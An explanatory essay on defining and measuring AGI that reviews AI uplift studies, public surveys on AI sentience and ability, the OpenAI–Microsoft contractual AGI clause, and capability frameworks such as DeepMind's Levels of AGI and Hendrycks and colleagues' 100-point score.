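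METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) described a way around developers' reluctance to work without AI. METR gave everyone the same task, speeding up a program that adapts an AI model, and randomly assigned them either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with a single task, and because it compared two models, it doesn't show how much either helps compared with no AI.

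Company-level evidence also suggests that AI now speeds up technical work. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that both AI coding assistants and AI agents raised coding productivity. These gains did not fully carry over into more finished software, in the case of agents because colleagues took longer to review the code. Developers who correctly feel that they are coding faster may therefore still misjudge how soon the product will be ready.

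METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined a whole AI company. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

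The developers' optimistic estimates from early 2025 may therefore be fairly accurate for the tools of late 2026. A programmer who said in both years that AI made the work 20% faster would probably have been wrong in 2025 but might be right, or even too cautious, in 2026, without having become any better at judging the tools.

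## Surveys of how many people think AI has a mind

Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, runs the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) surveys, the longest series on how many people see a mind in AI. It asked new samples of 1,099 to 1,344 American adults the same 86 questions in 2021, 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026.

Surveys have asked whether any existing robots or AIs are sentient. In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, 18% of respondents said yes. The figure was 18.8% in spring 2023 (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) and 17% in both late 2024 and November 2026, according to Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026).

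If the samples were as good as random ones, the true change from 2021 to 2026 was plausibly between a fall of four points and a rise of two. A large rise is therefore very unlikely, even though AI improved enormously in those years. The first respondents answered when LaMDA was still a private Google project, and the last answered two months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

Answers to some other questions did change. Respondents rated AI as having more emotions and feelings in 2023 than in 2021, but by 2026 the ratings had fallen back to the 2021 level. The share who thought sentient AIs would deserve respect fell from 75% in 2021 to 64% in 2026, and support for welfare standards to protect such AIs fell from 59% to 51%.

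### Asking for a yes or for any possibility

The best-known survey on this subject seems to contradict AIMS. In *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, Colombatto and Fleming (2024) asked 300 Americans how capable they thought ChatGPT was of conscious experience, and 67% said it had at least some capacity. In the University of Waterloo's announcement, Colombatto said that "for most of the general public, AI consciousness is already a reality".

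*Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* repeated the question in Poland with a much larger sample of 1,736 people, who rated ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 to 100. This time 74% attributed at least minimal consciousness to it. Older and more highly educated people were slightly more sceptical, and right-leaning people slightly less so.

The 67% and the 17% are compatible because the surveys counted different things. Someone who thinks there is a one in twenty chance that ChatGPT feels anything might choose 5 on a scale from 1 to 100, and would then count towards the 67%. That person would probably answer "no" or "not sure" in AIMS, and so would not count towards the 17%. Colombatto's remark is therefore too strong, since her survey shows only that most respondents did not rule out consciousness in ChatGPT.

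The results look much more alike if unsure respondents are counted the same way. In late 2024, 17% of AIMS respondents said that sentient AIs existed, 45% said they did not, and 38% were not sure, so 55% did not say no. A few months earlier, 57% of the 410 Americans in Colombatto and colleagues' trust experiment rated ChatGPT's consciousness above the lowest point on the scale. The match may be partly luck, since one question was about any robot or AI and the other only about ChatGPT.

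A rating of 5 is also ambiguous, since it could mean that ChatGPT is very unlikely to be conscious or that it is certainly conscious, but only dimly. *Tool or conscious entity?*, an article in the Waterloo student newspaper Imprint, quotes Colombatto as saying that some respondents attributed a little consciousness to ChatGPT and others were willing to call it as conscious as a human. The first group may include people who were only being cautious.

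An impression-based milestone could therefore depend on how a pollster words the question. If it required most people to think there is some chance that AI is conscious, it would already have been met in 2024. If it required most people to say yes outright, AI would have been about as far from meeting it in 2026 as in 2021.

### More use, but no more believers

Colombatto and Fleming also found that the more often people used ChatGPT, the more consciousness they attributed to it. The researchers had expected the opposite. If using a chatbot makes people see a mind in it, the share of Americans who believe in sentient AI should have risen as chatbots spread, but AIMS found no rise.

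A comparison of two samples from late 2024 makes the puzzle harder. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares answers to the AIMS questions from 1,510 people on Prolific with answers from the usual sample, labeled Ipsos after one of the firms that recruited it.

| | Ipsos sample | Prolific sample |
|---|---|---|
| Had talked with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |
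| Worked with AI | 19% | 31% |
| Thought sentient AI was possible | 35% | 41% |
| Thought sentient AI already existed | 17% | 11% |
| Thought it did not exist | 45% | 64% |

The Prolific sample had much more experience of AI but was less likely to think that sentient AI existed. Its members were slightly more likely to think sentient AI was possible, so their greater doubt seems to have been about the AI they knew rather than machine minds in general.

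Within the samples, however, people with more exposure to AI tended to see more mind in it. Pauketat and colleagues measured exposure by how often people read or watched material about AI. The Prolific sample's greater exposure predicted a score about 1.4 points higher on their index of mind perception, but the sample scored 5 points lower. The other characteristics they measured, such as age, income and politics, did not explain the gap. Something they did not measure must matter more. For example, Prolific's regular survey-takers could be reading the questions more carefully.

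Self-selection could explain why heavier users see more mind in AI even though belief that AI has a mind has not grown. People who readily see minds in things may be more drawn to chatbots, in which case use and belief would be correlated without either causing the other.

An example with invented figures shows how the share of people who say AI is sentient could stay flat while chatbot use grows. Suppose 20% of people are inclined to see minds in machines, and half of them say AI is sentient, compared with 10% of everyone else. The total is then 18%. At first, 60% of the inclined group and 15% of the others use chatbots, so 30% of users and 14% of non-users say AI is sentient. Later, 90% of the inclined group and 65% of the others use them, so 20% of users and 13% of non-users say AI is sentient. Use has nearly tripled, from 24% to 70% of the population, and users are still more likely than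 non-users to say AI is sentient, but the total is still 18% because nobody has changed their mind.

Familiarity may also explain the rise and fall in the AIMS ratings of emotions and feelings. A chatbot may seem more like a person at first, but less so after months of use, as people notice its mistakes and stock phrases. This would fit Heyselaar's suggestion that people respond socially only to new technology. New users would raise the average each year while experienced users lowered it. But the 18% in 2021 is hard to explain this way, because very few of those respondents could have been impressed by a modern chatbot.

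Sentience Institute favours a third explanation, that people are reacting against AI. Janet Pauketat, who led the survey, says that Americans resist giving sentient AIs moral consideration, as though such AIs already existed. Worry about harm from AI rose significantly over the five years, and support for a ban on developing sentient AI grew from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023, 66% in 2024 and 69% in 2026. People who feel threatened by AI may be reluctant to say it has feelings, especially if that might lead to AI having rights. This could explain why respect for sentient AI fell, but it fits less well with the share who think sentient AI exists, which barely changed while worry grew.

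An average that stays flat can also hide changes in opposite directions. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes an earlier survey about conversations with language models, in which the same cue made some people see more consciousness and others less. For example, an AI that talks about its feelings might convince one user that it is conscious and make another more doubtful. The survey also found that an AI's apparent knowledge affected these judgments less than its emotional expression and its reflection on its own thinking. If that finding is right, there is little reason to expect belief in AI sentience to rise as models learn more science.

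Some of the 17% may not hold the belief, since some people in any online survey click answers without reading the questions. If 5% of respondents did so in every wave, and a third of them happened to choose "yes", they would add nearly two percentage points to the total every year, regardless of what AI could do.

Repeated answers from the same people would best separate these explanations, but AIMS surveys a new sample in each wave. If self-selection is the cause, people who start using chatbots will already have been more inclined to see a mind in them, and their answers won't change much afterwards. If familiarity is the cause, the same person's ratings should rise after the first weeks of use and later fall. If a backlash is the cause, ratings should fall most among people who have become more worried, whether or not they use AI. The University of Waterloo's announcement lists changes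 within the same people over time as a subject for future research.

A simpler check would be to compare users with non-users in each wave. In the worked example, the share of users who say yes falls from 30% to 20% as more sceptical people start to use chatbots. Familiarity could cause a similar fall, so researchers would also have to ask how long people had used AI. Small samples make such comparisons difficult, but Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 for the first round of a new series on public attitudes to AI. If a series that large included the AIMS question, researchers could track fairly small groups of users.

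### Whether AI thinks better than people

Surveys about AI's thinking get very different answers from surveys about its feelings. In July 2026, the polling company YouGov asked 1,110 adult US citizens whether AI currently thinks better or worse than the average person. 33% said better, 29% said worse, and 25% said about the same. The margin of error is about four points, so the gap between "better" and "worse" could be due to chance. In total, 58% said AI thinks at least as well as the average person, more than three times the share of AIMS respondents who thought any AI was sentient.

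That is close to a public judgment on whether AGI exists, if AGI means an AI about as capable as people. But "think" can mean many things, and people's answers changed when YouGov named a kind of thinking. For questions that require factual knowledge, 44% said AI was better than people and 18% said it was worse. For complex reasoning, 33% said better and 28% worse, and for creativity, 25% said better and 37% worse. Two people who agree about everything AI does could therefore give opposite answers to the general question if one had facts in mind and the other had creativity in mind.

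The answers also depended on what people thought of the humans in the comparison. AI had a four-point lead over the average person, but a 13-point lead over Democrats and a 15-point lead over Republicans. These leads could all be accurate only if Americans who belong to neither party were much better thinkers than those who do. More likely, each party's supporters used the question to insult the other party. Similarly, 52% said that AI thinks better than Donald Trump, but only 23% said that it thinks better than the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, and 27% said that Tyson thinks better than AI.

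Americans who said they used AI a lot were more likely than those who rarely or never used it to rate it above humans on facts, reasoning and creativity. As with Colombatto and Fleming's result, the direction of cause is unclear. Heavy users may have learnt what AI can do, or people who already thought highly of it may use it more. Users do have more evidence about a chatbot's ability than about its feelings, though, since they can check, for example, whether the code it wrote runs.

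A poll that asked directly whether AGI already exists would be hard to interpret, because researchers don't agree on a definition and respondents would have to choose one. Forecasts are also hard to interpret. Pauketat and colleagues report that the American public expects sentient AI, humanlike AI, general intelligence and superintelligence all to emerge within two to five years. People could expect rapid progress from one to the next, or many respondents could fail to distinguish between them. If they don't distinguish between them, a poll on whether AGI exists would partly measure belief in sentient AI.

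### What the public and Anthropic's staff expect

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared American adults with the staff of Anthropic, the AI company that published the study. It asked both groups when AI would be able to match a skilled expert at each of eight tasks, which ranged from everyday emails to a Nobel-level scientific discovery. Respondents were told to judge what was technically possible, whether or not companies would use it.

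The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do but disagreed about the future. Ninety-one percent of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, but only 5% of American workers thought the same about their own work.

Both groups see the same published models, but Anthropic's staff also see what the company is developing, so they may be better informed about the next few years. However, people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to join an AI company, and staff gain financially if it does. The survey can't separate these influences.

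*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports that the researchers surveyed 10,980 members of the public through an opt-in online panel and 1,334 staff through an internal poll, both in August 2026. Between 12% and 21% of public respondents answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers left them out of the percentages. If they were counted, the 39% would fall to between 31% and 34%. Staff could skip questions but had no "don't know" option.

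When the researchers surveyed another 7,613 members of the public in September, 44% expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, up from 39% about a month earlier. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that month, but the survey doesn't show whether the release changed anyone's mind. The share of people who believe AI is sentient changed by about one point in five years. The comparison is rough because the surveys recruited people differently, but it suggests that news about AI affects people's views of its ability more than their views of its feelings.

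Anthropic's staff also reported saving much more time with AI than the public did. Among members of the public who used AI at work, 26% said that a task took a quarter of the time or less with it, compared with 59% of the staff. Sacher and colleagues used an economic model to work out what growth each person's answers implied. The median implied growth rate for the American economy in 2030 was 5.4% among the public and 17.1% among the staff. Beliefs about time saved contributed most to this gap, and the developers METR studied in early 2025 got those beliefs wrong. Anthropic's staff use much better tools and may well be right, but their estimates are still impressions, and a small error matters a great deal when the reported savings are this large. Someone who believes a task takes a quarter of the time with AI, when it really takes half, expects twice the output they will get.

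## Definitions of AGI based on use, revenue and growth

An adoption-based definition of AGI depends on how many people use AI, how much they pay for it, and whether the economy grows faster as a result, rather than on what people say about AI in surveys. Someone who wrongly tells a pollster that AI thinks better than the average person loses nothing, but a firm that wrongly trusts AI to answer its customers can lose them.

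### Profit, growth and everyday use

The most precise version is the profit threshold of about $100 billion reported in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. According to a report by The Information that Willison quotes, OpenAI would have achieved AGI "only when" its systems were able to generate that amount, which was the most its earliest investors could claim. That wording makes the profits a requirement, but there may have been others. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, a summary of the same report, adds that the systems had to outperform people at most commercially valuable work.

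Profits depend on the market as well as on the technology. If 500 million people paid $20 a month for a chatbot that only helps with emails and homework, the company would take in $120 billion a year. If a tenth of that were profit, it would earn $100 billion in profit in a little over eight years. But if three rival companies each had a model that could do almost any office job, they might undercut one another until prices barely covered the cost of running the models, and then none of them would ever earn that much.

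Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, proposed judging AI by economic growth. In early 2025, in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Satya Nadella*, he dismissed companies' own AGI announcements as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said that the real benchmark was the world economy growing at 10%. He argued that if AI is another Industrial Revolution, it should produce that kind of growth, and the big winners should be the industries that use AI rather than the companies that sell it. At 10% a year, the world economy would double in about seven years, compared with about 23 years at its normal growth rate of about 3%.

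Nadella was not very precise, since he also mentioned growth of 7%, and 5% after inflation for rich countries. A growth threshold also needs a way to establish that AI caused the growth, because China's economy grew by nearly 10% a year for about three decades without AI. Nadella had an interest in a high bar, because Microsoft would at that time have lost rights to OpenAI's technology if AGI had been declared. His benchmark may still be a good one. OpenAI had the opposite interest, so it is unsurprising that the two companies' leaders disagreed.

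Under the loosest definition, a system is AGI if people give it the jobs they once thought only a general intelligence could do, whatever researchers call it. Greg Brockman took roughly this view when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel" that the AGI era had begun. What people entrust to a system is better evidence than how they feel about it, because a firm that lets an AI agent pay its suppliers is taking a real risk. But nobody has said how much people must entrust to a system, or how many people must do so, for it to count as AGI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a 2024 interview quoted by Scientific American that he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time" and expected people to disagree even about the year it arrived. Siegler concludes that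 AGI has become a marketing term.

### Two readings of OpenAI's charter

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". Taken literally, this definition is about ability. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) adopts a similar definition because it emphasises measurable performance on tasks.

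The charter starts to look like an adoption-based definition when someone tries to apply it. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* raises the question of whether anyone could measure what the charter describes without putting the system to work. An insurance adjuster's job, for example, includes visiting angry customers and defending decisions months later, and an exam tests little of that. The obvious evidence that AI does the job better is that insurers use it and their costs and complaints fall. But if the law requires a human adjuster, insurers won't use AI, and anyone who relies on this evidence will mistake a legal limit for a lack of ability.

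Whether an AI system outperforms people at "most" work can depend on how work is measured. Suppose desk workers are 40% of the workforce and earn 60% of all wages, and an AI system outperforms them at all their work but can't do any other job. It outperforms people at most work if work is measured by wages, but not if it is measured by number of workers.

Prices also change as AI improves. Once a machine translates documents for almost nothing, translation makes up a smaller share of spending, so the machine's mastery of that job counts for less. This is an economic version of the AI effect. Fixing the list of jobs and their weights in advance, for instance at 2018 wages, would solve this, but the charter has no such list.

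### The AGI clause in the Microsoft agreement

For several years, a lot of money depended on this wording. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, putting $1 billion into a deal that excluded AGI. According to OpenAI's website, quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six member board will decide when we've attained AGI* in November 2023, the six directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI would decide when the company had "attained AGI", and Microsoft's licences would not cover the resulting system. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thought this was unusual but probably legal, and warned of a "big dispute" if OpenAI was sincere about its nonprofit mission. Later that month the board dismissed Altman, who returned within days, and most of the directors lost their seats.

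The agreement with the profit threshold also dates from 2023. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion by early that year, and according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026), Microsoft's planning documents set a target return of $92 billion. The threshold would have prevented OpenAI from declaring AGI and cutting Microsoft off before the investors could collect, which is probably why the definition included a sum of money. OpenAI was far from reaching that sum, since it was losing money in 2024 and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

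By October 2025, less depended on whether OpenAI was judged to have reached AGI. Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) published, Microsoft kept its rights to models and products through 2032, including any developed after AGI. But if a new expert panel verified that OpenAI had reached AGI, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would no longer be exclusive, and its Azure cloud service would no longer be the only host of OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses to access the models. Microsoft would also lose its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030, and its share of OpenAI's revenue, reportedly about 20% (Transformer, *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*). If OpenAI's revenue were $30 billion a year, for example, ending that share would save it about $6 billion a year. Yet The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set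 their own rules for AGI* reported that the companies had not disclosed who would be on the panel, what criteria it would use or what they meant by AGI.

The Reuters column compares this with catastrophe bonds, which pay insurers after a disaster. Early versions had vague terms, and one dispute over a 2008 hurricane took five years. Many later bonds pay out on an easily observed event, such as the wind reaching a certain speed at a certain place. Such a trigger can miss what the parties care about, because a slow storm can flood a city without much wind, but they can at least agree on whether it has happened. A profit threshold is also easy to check, but the reported one was less so because it depended on what OpenAI's systems could earn, not on what they had earned.

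In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement (OpenAI, 2026) that their contractual definition of AGI, and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it, were unchanged. Two months later they made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive, allowed OpenAI to sell its products through any cloud provider, and removed the link between AGI and OpenAI's payments. The payments now run through 2030, subject to a total cap, so an accountant can check when they should stop.

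At the GPT-6 Astra briefing that September, a journalist asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The term may have mattered for a while in Amazon's investment in OpenAI, part of which could depend on the company going public or achieving AGI, according to a report cited by Reuters. However, Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon had paid its full $50 billion by the end of July 2026, before Astra came out.

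### From the laboratory to the economy

Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages that people often merge when they talk about AGI "arriving". Their report synthesizes published work, so it is useful for sorting claims rather than for new evidence. Language models drafted most of it, and the researchers checked it.

The stages are capability, deployment and societal transformation. Capability begins when a system with a given ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment begins when people build that ability into widely used products or ways of working. Transformation begins when AI has large, measurable effects on things like productivity, jobs or national security.

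A company may have a capable system but not deploy it widely because of law, safety, cost or a wish to keep an advantage to itself. Even after deployment, economic transformation can take time because people have to reorganise their work before a new technology raises productivity. Sarma and colleagues cite research on American manufacturing, where productivity across the sector rose two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity. The economist Paul David attributed much of the delay to how factories used electricity. At first, many replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor that drove the same shafts and belts. The big gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work.

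Nadella expects a similar problem with AI. He recalled that before personal computers, multinational companies prepared forecasts by sending faxes around, turning them into an internal memo and having people enter the numbers. Spreadsheets helped only once companies changed that process.

AI could spread much faster, because a company can release software to the whole world at once. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues add that very capable AI might help people deploy it. But signing up for a chatbot, like buying the motor, is easier than reorganizing work to make use of it.

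Even with equally able AI, whether the economy ever meets Nadella's benchmark of 10% annual growth could depend on the speed of deployment. Suppose AI takes over, at almost no cost, the tasks that account for 30% of the world's work, and the people who did those tasks move to the other 70%. Output can then rise to 1/0.7 times its earlier level, an increase of about 43%. Spread over five years, that increase adds about 7 percentage points to the usual 3% annual growth, bringing it above 10%. Spread over 20 years, it adds less than 2 points, and growth stays below 5%.

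### Users without ability, and ability without users

An adoption-based definition can classify a system as AGI too early. By its own count, Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users in 2025. A companion app can succeed by being affectionate and available at any hour, even if it can't prepare a tax return or find a bug in a program. If such an app had a billion users who each paid $10 a month, it would take in $120 billion a year, more than most economic thresholds would require.

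Even when a product is more capable, a jump in users may be a poor measure of its ability. ChatGPT was a model tuned for conversation, from a series that programmers could already use through OpenAI's API. It gained 100 million users within two months mostly because OpenAI offered it through a free chat window. A forecaster who tracked only user numbers would have seen a breakthrough in the winter of 2022, although much of the model's improvement was months old by then.

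Definitions based on use, revenue or growth can also miss a strong system because nobody outside the company uses it. LaMDA had no public users when Blake Lemoine was talking to it. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with Microsoft had a category for models "intended for internal deployment or research only". A model in that category that could do every job in the economy would have no customers, no revenue and no effect on growth. It would still matter a great deal to a government worried about its theft, and to competitors if the company used it to build its next model. This is why some researchers argue for judging a system by its potential rather than its deployment.

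### What the current figures count

Adoption figures depend heavily on whether they count people or firms. In October 2025, Altman said that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. Around the same time, about one in ten American firms told the US Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. Both figures have probably risen since, but a threshold of a billion users could be far easier to meet than a threshold of half of all firms using AI.

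Prior (2026), in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*, reports that Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, puts OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue at about 70%. If the two figures count the same things, Microsoft's AI revenue was about $34 billion, up from the $13 billion a year that Patel quoted in early 2025.

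But much of this money moved between partners. Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, and OpenAI agreed in 2025 to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Part of what Microsoft sells to OpenAI is the computing OpenAI uses to train and run its models, which it can pay for with investors' money as well as customers'. OpenAI also still owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of June, a quarter of the year's total. Most of Microsoft's AI revenue therefore shows how much computing one AI company buys, and is much weaker evidence of what that computing is worth to a hospital or a bank.

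At Davos in January 2026, Nadella said that a "telltale sign" of a bubble would be if only technology companies were benefiting (*AI boom could falter without wider adoption, Microsoft chief Satya Nadella warns*, The Irish Times, 2026). About 70% of Microsoft's own AI revenue comes from a single AI developer, which is some evidence of the problem he described. This matters because of the scale of the spending. According to Reuters, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle planned capital expenditure of more than $700 billion in 2026.

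### Why paying customers are good evidence

A company can train a model on questions like those in a benchmark, and leaderboard voters may never notice a wrong answer. A paying customer instead tests the model on her own work, discovers at least some of its mistakes when they cause her problems, and can cancel at the end of the month. Nadella calls revenue from running models a "governor" on hype. He also points out that corporate buyers insist on having several suppliers, so they can compare models on the same work.

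People outside the company can also check economic evidence. Auditors examine revenue and national statistics offices measure growth, and neither needs access to the model. Many policies are meant to respond to economic effects. A labour ministry deciding when to expand retraining needs to know whether employers have stopped hiring, and a model's score on a reasoning test indicates only what might happen. Sarma and colleagues argue that labour and education policy can follow economic effects, while safety and security measures should follow capability, because a dangerous system can do harm before many people use it.

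Customers can still be wrong about whether a product helps them. The programmers in METR's 2025 experiment believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down, and they would probably have been happy to renew their subscriptions. A firm that relied on their opinion would have kept paying for a tool that slowed its work. It might notice this in its output over several years, but adoption figures rarely show whether customers have measured the benefit or assumed it.

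Low prices weaken the evidence further. If a service costs $50 a month to supply and sells for $20, we know that its customers value it at $20 or more, but not how many would pay $50. A company with generous investors can keep prices below cost for years, as OpenAI's losses suggest. A profit threshold handles this better than a user or revenue threshold.

Bundling can turn people who never chose AI into paying AI customers. In January 2025, Microsoft added its Copilot assistant to its household Office subscriptions in the United States and raised the price by $3 a month. Subscribers who wanted only a word processor and did nothing became paying AI customers. The number of people who open the assistant every week would be more informative, though some of them will have opened it by accident.

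People also keep using a product out of habit. Nadella credits ChatGPT's position in the app stores to its early lead, which OpenAI turned into a lasting advantage. Someone with two years of conversations in one app may stay with it after a rival has become better, and many people protested the loss of GPT-4o, an older model. A stricter count of adoption would include only customers who bought the AI separately, paid at least what it cost to supply, and renewed after trying a competitor. Companies have little reason to publish that number, which would be much smaller than the ones they announce.

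## Definitions of AGI based on measured ability

A capability-based definition works even for a system with no customers, because testers can measure the system's abilities directly. But someone still has to choose which abilities to test, which people to compare the system with, and what score is enough. Researchers have made these choices very differently.

### Levels of AGI

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" is the best-known scheme of this kind. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, compared nine earlier definitions, from the Turing test to OpenAI's charter, and drew up six principles for a better one:

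1. Judge what a system can do, whatever process it uses.
2. Count both generality (the range of tasks) and performance (how well the system does them).
3. Require cognitive tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but not physical tasks.
4. Judge a system's potential, whether or not anyone has deployed it.
5. Test with realistic tasks that people value, even if these are harder to score.
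6. Define stages on the way to AGI rather than a single endpoint.

The first principle leaves out how a system works, including whether it is conscious or understands. Morris and colleagues note that there is no agreed test for consciousness, and argue that a system's effects on the world depend on what it can do. Copying the brain doesn't seem necessary, since today's language models don't learn as people do. They add that a definition could come to include how a system works if researchers get better at reading a model's inner workings.

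A drawback of ignoring mechanism is that a program that looks up its answers in a stored table can pass the same test as one that works them out. Morris and colleagues want a "living" benchmark to which testers keep adding tasks, which the program with the table would eventually fail.

One argument against requiring deployment for AGI is that legal, ethical or safety concerns can keep a capable system off the market. Another is that testers can check for dangerous abilities in a sealed environment, which would be impossible if only real-world use counted.

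The scheme is a grid of performance against generality, which is either narrow or general. The examples are the ones Morris and colleagues gave in 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
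| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet |

A general system's level is the one it reaches on *most* cognitive tasks. The chatbots of 2023 were already Competent at writing short essays but only Emerging at most other tasks, so Morris and colleagues classed them as Emerging AGI. They thought Competent AGI best matched most earlier definitions of AGI, and that the definition in OpenAI's charter was closer to Exceptional AGI.

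The weak point of the scheme is the word "most", because Morris and colleagues declined to say what share of tasks it requires. They expected the share to be very high but below 100%, since people aren't good at everything either. They also published no benchmark, so two careful testers could place the same model on different levels. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised the scheme for treating generality as all or nothing, and proposed five degrees of it instead.

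A separate scale has six levels of autonomy, from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully autonomous agent. Greater ability makes the higher levels possible, but people still decide how much control to hand over. A hospital could use an Expert AGI only as a consultant, when a doctor wants a second opinion. OpenAI's charter makes autonomy part of its definition of AGI, which requires "highly autonomous" systems. Morris and colleagues list anthropomorphism among the risks at the collaborator level, where people might form relationships with AI personalities.

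### Ten faculties and a human sample

DeepMind's March 2026 framework specifies some of what the levels left open. Burnell and colleagues list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions (such as planning and resisting impulses). Two more, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the others.

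The proposed test has three steps. Testers first give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty, using private questions that its developer hasn't seen. An independent organisation checks both the tasks and the results. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should represent the adult population, except that everyone in it has at least finished upper secondary school. Finally, testers work out what percentage of the people the system beat in each faculty. The result is a profile of ten percentiles rather than a single score.

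A system's measured ability depends greatly on which people it is compared with. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the skill, while Burnell and colleagues compare it with adults in general. A system with basic Finnish would do better at Finnish than more than 99% of the world's adults, but worse than nearly every Finn.

Even the same kind of test can give very different human baselines. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* examines the human scores for ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests. Two people scored 97% and 98% on the first version's private tasks. A separate study gave the public tasks to 1,729 workers recruited online, who averaged 64% on the evaluation set. An AI that scored 80% would have been well below the first baseline and well above the second.

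Burnell and colleagues' framework is mainly a plan for measuring AGI. Many of the tests it requires don't exist yet, so they illustrated their profiles with hypothetical systems. They found the largest gaps in tests for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, and Google offered $200,000 in prizes in a public contest to design tests for those five abilities.

### A score out of 100

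*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) did publish scores. It defines AGI as an AI at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult, and takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. That theory comes from more than a century of factor analysis of people's scores on mental tests. Gray and colleagues used the same method to study perceptions of mind.

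Hendrycks and colleagues used the theory to define ten abilities, each worth 10 points. To measure these abilities, they adapted tests that psychologists use on people. They count a system as AGI if it earns all 100 points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
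| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Seeing | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The table also shows why human tests may not suit machines. A machine can have one skill without the others that usually go with it in people. GPT-4, for example, had 8 points out of 10 for knowledge and none for reasoning. Morris and colleagues had already warned that researchers should check whether a human test measures the same thing in a computer before relying on it.

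Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories because they could not reliably retain what they learnt from recent experience. Hendrycks and colleagues regard a search tool or a very long prompt as a workaround that hides this weakness, whereas Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its tools. So an assistant that saves notes in a file and rereads them the next day could score zero on memory under the first approach and do well under the second. It isn't obvious which approach is right, because notes can make an assistant more dependable without improving its own memory, as a diary can for a forgetful person.

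The score isn't meant to predict economic effects. Hendrycks and colleagues left out specialised professional skills and wrote that they were measuring "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". Like most well-educated adults, a system with all 100 points might be unable to do an accountant's job.

### Averages and weak spots

Suppose one system scores at the 90th percentile of the human sample on nine of Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties and at the 30th on the tenth. Its average percentile is (9 × 90 + 30)/10 = 84. A second system scores at the 55th percentile on all ten, so its average is 55.

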